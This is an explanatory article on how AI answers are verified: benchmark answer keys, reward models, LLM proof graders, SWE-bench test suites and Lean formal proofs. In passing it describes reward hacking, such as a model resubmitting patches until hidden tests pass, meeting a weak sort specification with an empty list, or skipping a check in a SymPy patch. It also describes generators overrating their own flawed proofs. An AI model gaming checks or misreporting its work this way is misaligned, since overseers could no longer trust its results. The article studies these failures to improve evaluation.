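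After the physicists removed the faulty questions and a new grader marked the rest, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% on PHYBench and from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics. On PHYBench, the model received credit for many correct answers that the old grader had rejected. On HLE-Physics, its score rose because the physicists dropped 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed. It received credit for about 96 answers before the review (47.3% of 202) and about 91 after it (78.7% of 116). The physicists had good reasons to drop those questions, but they did not review the ones the model had passed, so any wrong answers that matched wrong keys still count in its favour.

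In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the answer key faulty in 16. They didn't select questions by whether a model had failed them, so their result is probably a better guide to how often such keys are wrong than a review of failed questions would be. It doesn't count questions that are merely ambiguous. With error rates this high, a strong model's disagreement with the key is a good reason to solve the problem again before marking the model wrong.

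### Right answers from bad reasoning

A model can also make a mistake and still reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 numbered, step-by-step solutions to 79 of these physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, but 24 of those contained a false step. One question was how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that the values come in identical pairs. Two values it treated as equal were about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was still right because both are below 14.

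Only two of the 24 errors undermined the argument for the answer. Eight were in explorations that the model abandoned or later repaired, seven were in additional claims, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the result. Checking the reasoning would therefore add little for someone who needs only the answer to a question like these. It matters more when people will reuse the derivation or when the task is a proof.

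### Scoring the outcome or each step

Researchers call a model that scores solutions a reward model, because developers often use its scores as rewards in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides these models into two types. An outcome reward model takes the problem and the whole solution and returns one score. A process reward model scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it.

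Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained an early outcome model in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They compiled about 8,500 school-level problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right. The verifier learned to predict these labels with a score r between 0 and 1. The usual training penalty is −log r for a correct solution and −log(1 − r) for a wrong one, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.3 if it is wrong.

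For each test problem, the verifier scored 100 candidate solutions and selected the highest-scoring one. With its help, a generator with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. Performance improved up to about 400 candidates and then declined, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Training also led the verifier to give high scores to lucky solutions like the one about the spectrum, because they were labeled correct.

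For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, paid people to label individual steps in mathematical solutions, and released 800,000 labels covering 75,000 solutions. They compared ways of choosing among 1,860 candidate solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome model for 72.4%. The most common answer, which requires no verifier, was correct for 69.6%.

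Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so Peiyi Wang and colleagues automated it in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). A model starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. A simpler version marks the step as good if any continuation succeeds. OmegaPRM, a later system that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, uses binary search to find the first error with fewer tests. It tests a step in the middle of the solution, then searches the second half if continuations from there still succeed, or the first half if they don't. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16.

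These labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is true. A false step can score well if the model tends to correct it later, and a sound step can score zero if the model is too weak to finish the problem. The method also needs an answer key, and a wrong key corrupts the labels of every step.

According to the survey, process models are often better for choosing among solutions with many steps, if reliable step labels exist. Their advantage is less clear when a generator is trained on their scores.

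### Combining the step scores

Choosing between solutions requires combining a process model's step scores into one number. Suppose the model scores four steps 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which here gives 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 0.54. If the scores are accurate probabilities and errors are independent, the product is the chance that every step is correct. Math-Shepherd used the lowest score, which here is 0.60.

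The two rules differ most on long solutions. If each of twenty steps is rated 0.97, the product is also 0.54, although no single step looks doubtful.

| Solution | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps rated 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Ten steps, each rated 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Twenty steps, each rated 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

Some penalty for length is reasonable, because a longer argument has more places to go wrong. But choosing by product also favours solutions that put more into each step or leave steps out. If a model wrote the twenty-step argument in ten longer lines and the verifier still rated each line 0.97, the product would rise to 0.74 without any change in the mathematics.

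The minimum avoids this problem but treats a solution with five doubtful steps the same as a solution with one, and a single mistaken low score is enough to give a good solution a low overall score. Both rules depend on what counts as a step. Some systems merge neighbouring steps, and others divide the text according to the model's confidence. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the product and the minimum in their tests, so the choice matters mainly when candidate solutions vary a lot in length.

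### Verifiers that explain their verdicts

A generative verifier writes a critique before it gives a score. This takes longer than giving only a score, but people can check the critique, whereas a score of 0.60 doesn't show what might be wrong with a step. In the comparisons that Liu and colleagues surveyed, generative verifiers usually did better than score-only verifiers built from the same underlying model. However, a critique can contain errors, including descriptions of flaws that aren't in the solution.

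In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek added a second check to deal with invented flaws. They wanted a verifier that could check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language without a reference solution. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier lists the problems it finds and then predicts the score. If it predicts s′ and the mathematicians gave s, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

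A verifier that gives a fatally flawed proof a 0 earns this reward in full, even if it invented every flaw it reported. The team therefore trained a second model to read the proof and the critique and judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the second model's rating, so a correct score supported by invented flaws can earn nothing.

The second check raised the average quality of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 but did not change the accuracy of its scores. The rise in quality may be somewhat inflated, because the ratings came from the same second model that the verifier was trained to get high ratings from.

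Because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, Shao and colleagues could also use the two models to label new proofs without human help:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The second model examines each critique that reports a flaw, several times over, and a majority decides whether the critique is valid.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
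4. If no critique reports a genuine flaw, the proof receives a 1.
5. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The team also found that a generator asked to assess its own proof tended to rate it correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded the generator for assessing its proofs accurately as well as for writing good ones.

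For the hardest problems, the finished system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping once a proof passed 64 separate critiques. Experts gave its proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human contestant scored 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 critiques, and on the others the system usually identified the real flaws in its own work.

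Critiques from a single model are not independent, and a type of error that the model never detects will get past all 64. If they were independent, and each had a 10% chance of catching a particular flaw, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 cases. The experts' marks are stronger evidence that the method works, although they cover only competition problems.

### How well models grade proofs

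Most model judges have no such special training, and studies from 2026 found that they agree with experts less than experts agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions that deserved marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the difference between marks, so a difference of three counts nine times as much as a difference of one.

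Two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Most of the models whose average error the study reports in detail were too generous. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 marks too many and Kimi K2.5 gave more than two too many. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample had only 48 solutions and these models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

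Ospanov and colleagues also tried having a model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7, then choose a mark by rating how fair the defences are. The model returns most often to marks that look promising or that it has rarely examined. Compared with a majority vote over 16 attempts, this method raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro but made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which stayed at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't yet grade a proof of something new.

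The choice of judge can matter more than the method. In *MathNet* (2026), four models graded Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to 35 olympiad problems. Llama 4 accepted 72% and GPT-4.1 accepted 31%, while human experts accepted 47%. The four models averaged 46%, close to the experts' figure only because some accepted too many solutions and others too few. Averaging several judges may therefore be good enough to estimate a generator's strength, but it doesn't show that any of them graded a particular proof correctly.

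*GTBench* (2026) reports a similar gap on proofs in graph theory. Ordinary kappa, which ignores the size of a disagreement, averaged between 0.61 and 0.68 among experts and 0.50 between experts and the model judge. The judge accepted 9% of the answers that Llama 3.3 wrote without worked examples, while the experts accepted none. It seems to have accepted short, incorrect proofs because they sounded plausible.

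According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap open models match leading models on pass-or-fail verdicts of proofs at 1–10% of the cost. Accepting a proof only if several verdicts are unanimous increases precision, while a majority vote accepts more of the correct proofs. If a machine-checked proof isn't practical, unanimity is the better rule for someone who plans to build on the accepted proofs.

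### Finding the first wrong step

A verifier can give the right overall mark even if it has misunderstood the proof, so asking it to locate the error is a stricter test. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models their 237 physics solutions, 107 of which contained an error, and asked each model to identify the first false step, if there was one. Physicists had labelled most of the solutions and two other AI models had labelled all of them, with the lead author settling disagreements.

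Without the answer key, the models named the exact step containing the error in 26% of the faulty solutions on average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best at telling faulty solutions from sound ones, flagging 73% of the faulty solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. Locating the error is hard for people too. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. The models found the step more often, 38% of the time, on 19 solutions where all the sources of labels had agreed on it.

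When given the correct final answer, the models located the error exactly in 38% of all the faulty solutions, more than without it. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Most of this gain came from comparing answers. When a solution's final answer was wrong, the models flagged the error 30 percentage points more often than before. When the final answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, having the correct answer gave no measurable help. A program that compared only the final answers would have reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on these solutions.

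Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models a wrong answer key and told them it was known to be correct. In one version, the key matched the faulty solution's conclusion. The models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them without a key but only 19% with the false one. In 177 cases, a model had located the first error without a key, but in 98 of these it passed the solution when given the false key.

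In the other version, the false answer contradicted a sound solution. The models flagged these solutions 58 percentage points more often, and 83% of the new objections were to a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than to the conclusion. A wrong answer key can therefore cause a model judge to report nonexistent errors in sound reasoning, as well as miss real ones. Since 16 of the 99 questions had faulty keys, this could easily happen in ordinary use.

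One precaution is to have the verifier judge the reasoning before it sees the correct answer. When the models gave a verdict without the answer and could revise it after seeing the answer, they identified the exact step with the error 42% of the time, slightly more often than when they had the answer from the start. But they also withdrew some correct objections to solutions that had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, so the original verdict is worth keeping too.

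## Checking programs by running tests

A verifier can judge a program without reading its code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing each result with the expected one. Programmers call each comparison a test and a collection of tests a test suite. They have relied on test suites for decades to check each other's work. A suite can miss errors in cases it doesn't cover, and it can reject a correct program over details that don't matter.

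### How a test suite reaches a verdict

The best-known example is SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), two groups of tests then decide whether the patch counts as correct:

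- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' own fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests, also known as regression tests, pass both before and after the fix. They check whether the patch has broken anything else.

The patch must pass every test in both groups. The initial failure matters because a test that already passes on the old code can't show that the patch fixed anything.

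The tests run in a container, an isolated software environment with fixed versions of Python and everything else the project needs. Isolation limits the damage a bad patch can do to the rest of the machine, and fixed versions keep a correct patch from failing because of, for example, the wrong operating system. The patch must also have no influence over the verdict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment on repairing the programming language PHP in which the patched software helped to judge its own tests. The paper recommends recording every test's result, so that nobody mistakes a skipped test for a passed one.

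SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can break a feature covered by another file and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on accepted patches from three coding systems. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

### A wrong program that passes three tests

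Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give a small example from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. The task is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer, slightly simplified, was:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line finds the shared elements and sorts them. The third turns them into a set, a Python structure that doesn't keep its elements in order, and then back into a list. The first three tests below come from HumanEval, and Liu and colleagues added the fourth.

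| First list | Second list | Expected | Returned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] | Pass |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | Pass |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | Pass |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] | Fail |

The first three passes are luck, because the standard version of Python places whole numbers in a small set according to their remainder after division by eight. So 2, 3 and 4 come out in order, but 8, which has remainder 0, comes out before 1 and 6.

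A common measure of a test suite's quality is coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Coverage doesn't help here, because each of the first three tests runs every line of the function. Mutation testing is more informative. It plants small bugs in a correct program, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and counts how many the tests catch.

### Generating stronger tests

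Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that finds such cases automatically. ChatGPT generated about 30 difficult inputs for each HumanEval task, and a program then varied them, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. This raised the average number of tests per task from fewer than 10 to 764. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT overtook it.

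EvalPlus takes its expected results from a reference solution, but HumanEval's own reference solutions had defects in 18 of the 164 tasks. A missing pair of brackets made one date-checking function reject the 31st of every month. Liu and colleagues had to rewrite the solutions before they could trust the new tests.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had screened for quality. A language model first writes tests for the parts of the code that the fix affects. It then writes wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests that reject them. The original tests had accepted 11,041 patches from 30 leading coding systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

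In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only the password "secret". The 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text passed that test but would fail on a password stored as a number.

Generated tests can also reject correct programs. When Yu and colleagues read through their results, they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' own fix, and they had to correct those tests. Anyone who strengthens a test suite should therefore also check that it accepts correct programs written in different ways.

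### Random inputs and stated properties

Having to write an expected result for every input limits how many inputs a test suite can include. Property-based testing avoids this by stating a rule that every correct output must satisfy. A generator draws random valid inputs, the program runs on each, and a check called an oracle tests whether the output obeys the rule (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*). Hypothesis, a widely used Python tool, tries 100 inputs by default. If one fails, it searches for a simpler input that also fails, which makes the bug easier to understand.

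For the function above, one rule is that the output must be in ascending order. Running the function on random lists of numbers would soon reveal a violation. But this rule alone is too weak, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. That program would also satisfy a second rule requiring every element of the output to appear in both input lists. It fails only if a rule requires every shared element to appear in the output. Naziri and colleagues make the same point about a sorting function that loses elements but passes any test that checks only the order.

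Random testing also misses rare failures. If a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs the generator draws, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 tests, a bug that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected 37% of the time, and one that affects 0.1% goes undetected 90% of the time. It takes about 300 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and that holds only for inputs drawn in the same way.

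Language models can now write these tests. Naziri and colleagues used an AI agent to test ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and sent 180 bug reports to the developers. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. When the study appeared, the developers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected 3, and not yet answered the rest. The agent took most of its rules from the programs' documentation. It still needs supervision, because in an earlier evaluation by the tool's creators, only 28 of 50 sampled reports described real bugs.

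Random inputs work best alongside hand-picked ones. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 faulty HumanEval solutions. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because random inputs cover a wide range, while a hand-picked input can target a special case that a random generator might never produce.

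### Comparing two programs

When a trusted program for the same task already exists, a verifier can use differential testing, which runs both programs on the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs. The trusted program might be an older version or a slower but simpler one. With this method, testers don't need to write expected results or rules. EvalPlus works this way.

A difference doesn't prove that the new program is wrong, because the task may allow more than one behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests that pass with the developers' patch and fail with the AI system's, or the reverse. They found such tests for 29.6% of the AI patches that the benchmark had accepted. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. For the rest, the difference alone didn't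 establish an error, often because the issue didn't specify the right behaviour.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy wrongly reported that ordinary points had imaginary coordinates and rejected them. The AI system's patch stopped the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This patch passed the benchmark's tests. The new test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, and the patched library wrongly allowed it.

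### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests come from the change that fixed each issue. The developers wrote them to confirm their fix, so the tests may check for things that aren't in the issue. In one task, the issue was a report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored an option called "copy". The test required a warning in the exact words that the developers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the model couldn't see.

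In 2024, OpenAI set out to remove SWE-bench tasks whose tests might reject valid solutions. It had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer raised a serious concern that the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded these tasks and those with other serious faults, then chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

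Many tests that were too strict survived the review. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that excessive strictness is harder to prove than weakness. A wrong patch that passes proves that a suite is too weak, but a failing patch doesn't prove that the suite is too strict, because the patch may be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu therefore showed two AI models the issue and the tests and asked whether a competent developer, working only from the issue, could write a correct patch that would fail. They counted a task as too strict only when both models answered yes.

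The two models flagged 89% of the tasks that people had already found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. The 4% figure may be too low, because nearly all leading coding systems had solved the "fine" tasks. Across whole benchmarks, the models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set with 731 public tasks. One flagged issue was only about stopping a Django date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the test required the field to return the text "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention.

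As a further check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, of which 61% now passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, since looser tests also let through more errors. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% still suggests that many of the original rejections were mistakes.

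### Keeping the tests hidden

SWE-bench doesn't show its tests to the model, which makes reward hacking harder. Wu and colleagues argue that the test results should also stay hidden until the model has chosen its final patch. Otherwise the model can keep submitting patches until one passes. If a test suite accepts 5% of wrong patches and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten wrong patches passes is about 40%.

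A model can write its own tests to use while it works, leaving the hidden tests for the final check. But if the model has misread the issue, its tests will probably reflect the same mistake. They are therefore more useful for catching slips than for deciding whether the program does what the user wanted.

Hidden tests also lose their value if the model saw the answers in training. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, whose fixes are online. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 worked out from its memory of Django's release notes that it might need this parameter. A correct answer to such a task is weak evidence of the model's programming skill.

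### OpenAI's two audits

The "edit_only" case comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). By then the best scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models. It selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

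They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test loaded a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so any solution that used another name failed immediately. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue hadn't requested. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

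These percentages apply only to the hard tasks. The review found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI didn't review the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Strict tests are probably rarer among those, since the model kept passing them, but weak tests could be common, and a review of a model's failures would miss them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

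That recommendation lasted less than five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. An automatic filter had first read the instructions, tests and model attempts for every task and flagged 286. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks in parallel:

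- AI agents, working with full access to each project's code, ran the tests and studied where models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed a judgement from the issue, the tests and the developers' fix before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

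Both groups found tests that were too strict or too weak, and instructions that were incomplete or misleading. The engineers agreed with the agents' choice of fault in 74% of cases, and reported several faults in one task more often than the agents did. The two groups differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI concludes that the agents were more cautious, but the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, which may have made them more inclined to find faults.

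Neither group looked at the other 445 tasks, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed. The filter may have missed weak tests in particular. In February, the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a forum post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One issue asked for a way to register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests contained a bug and would have failed a correct solution.

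A third estimate comes from Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark called DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, collected patches from ten model configurations and had a model judge assess them. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in the result, and the judge's errors could affect the figures for both benchmarks. Still, SWE-bench Pro's high false rejection rate fits what Aggarwal and Hu found.

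### Whether the project would accept the code

A patch can pass fair and thorough tests and still be one no project would want. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often this happens. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, as if deciding whether to merge them.

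Maintainers don't always agree, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know which changes were human-written, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

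The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are failures of the test suite, because tests check what a program does and can't detect code that works but will be hard to maintain. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers more often found that its changes didn't resolve the issue. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did.

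METR cautions that the study doesn't show that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. It adds that better instructions might solve many of the quality problems, and that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models. The sample covers three of twelve projects, and the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, a testing tool. Stronger models have come out since the study.

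METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. It checked this on a small, non-random sample and found a change that the tests had wrongly rejected for only 1 of 27 issues. The later work on strict tests suggests that such cases are more common than that. If so, the gap between the benchmark and the maintainers is somewhat smaller than METR reported.

### What a pass establishes

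Passing a test suite shows that a program gave the expected results on the tested inputs in one software environment. Researchers call a patch that passes "plausible". According to Wu and colleagues, calling it correct also requires that the tests cover the behaviour that matters, that their expected results are right, and that the environment ran and recorded them properly. Even then, the tests check only the program's behaviour.

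How much these gaps matter depends on the use. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the scores of the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 14.6 points. Counting the patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise scores by about 7 to 12 points. The two corrections partly cancel, so a benchmark score can be roughly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. This doesn't help someone deciding whether to use a particular patch. They should run the project's full suite, add random tests for any rule they can state, and read the code. If a failure on even one untested input would be unacceptable, they need a proof.

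## Checking mathematics and software by formal proof

People write formal proofs with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of an argument written in an exact language. Two widely used ones are Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to check software, and Rocq, formerly called Coq. Writing out every step by hand is so slow that for a long time mostly specialists wrote formal proofs. In 2026, AI systems wrote formal proofs that ran to millions of lines.

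### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. P and Q are any two claims, ∧ means "and", and h is a proof of P ∧ Q. The conclusion is Q ∧ P. The second line is the proof. A proof of Q ∧ P consists of a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and h contains both, as h.right and h.left. Lean would reject ⟨h.left, h.right⟩ because h.left proves P where a proof of Q is required.

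In longer proofs, people and AI systems leave many of the steps to tactics, programs that search for the missing parts of an argument. Tactics can be complicated and contain bugs, but everything they find must pass through the kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this check makes proof writing one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again, whereas a model judge grading a proof in ordinary prose might accept it.

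The kernel can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one that, in the summer of 2026, briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The usual precaution is to check the proof with more than one kernel. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, versions of Lean's kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

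### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a user wants a sorting program that is proved correct, and writes this specification:

```
def SortsCorrectly (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

Here f is a program that turns one list of whole numbers into another. The specification requires that, for every input list xs, no number in the output is larger than a number that comes after it. An AI system could meet it with a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list:

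```
theorem empty_list_sorts : SortsCorrectly (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

This proof is valid. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, and List.Pairwise.nil is Lean's name for that fact. The kernel is right to accept it. The mistake is in the specification, which doesn't require the output to have the same elements as the input. One more condition repairs it:

```
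  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

Perm means that the output is a rearrangement of the input. If the specification only required every number in each list to appear somewhere in the other, a program could turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and still satisfy it.

The kernel can determine whether a proof proves its statement, but not whether the statement matches what the user meant, because the user's intention isn't in the file. A developer who trains a model by rewarding accepted proofs should therefore expect reward hacking wherever the specifications are weak.

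Experts make this kind of mistake too. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of IronFleet, a formally verified system for coordinating several computers. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. When researchers in that earlier study switched off the code that filters out repeated requests, the damaged program still passed verification. A later project found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

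A proof can also cover something other than the software it is meant to check. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had a model translate another of the company's software packages into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a proof covers only the translation, so it misses any feature of the original code that the translation leaves out. Their point is sound, though they write for a company that sells verification services.

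### Reading the statement

The main defence is for people to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which is often much less work than reading the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anyone who knows what powers are can check that a formal version matches this claim.

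The computer-checked proof that Anthropic published in 2026 is 13 million lines long and defines many advanced concepts. Readers can trust the result without checking the definitions that the theorem's statement doesn't use, because a mistake in one of them might make the proof fail but can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Anthropic also ran a program that confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

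Some statements take experts to check. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the actual problem. About two weeks after the announcement, they said they were satisfied. They also said they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. They didn't need to, since Lean had checked the logic.

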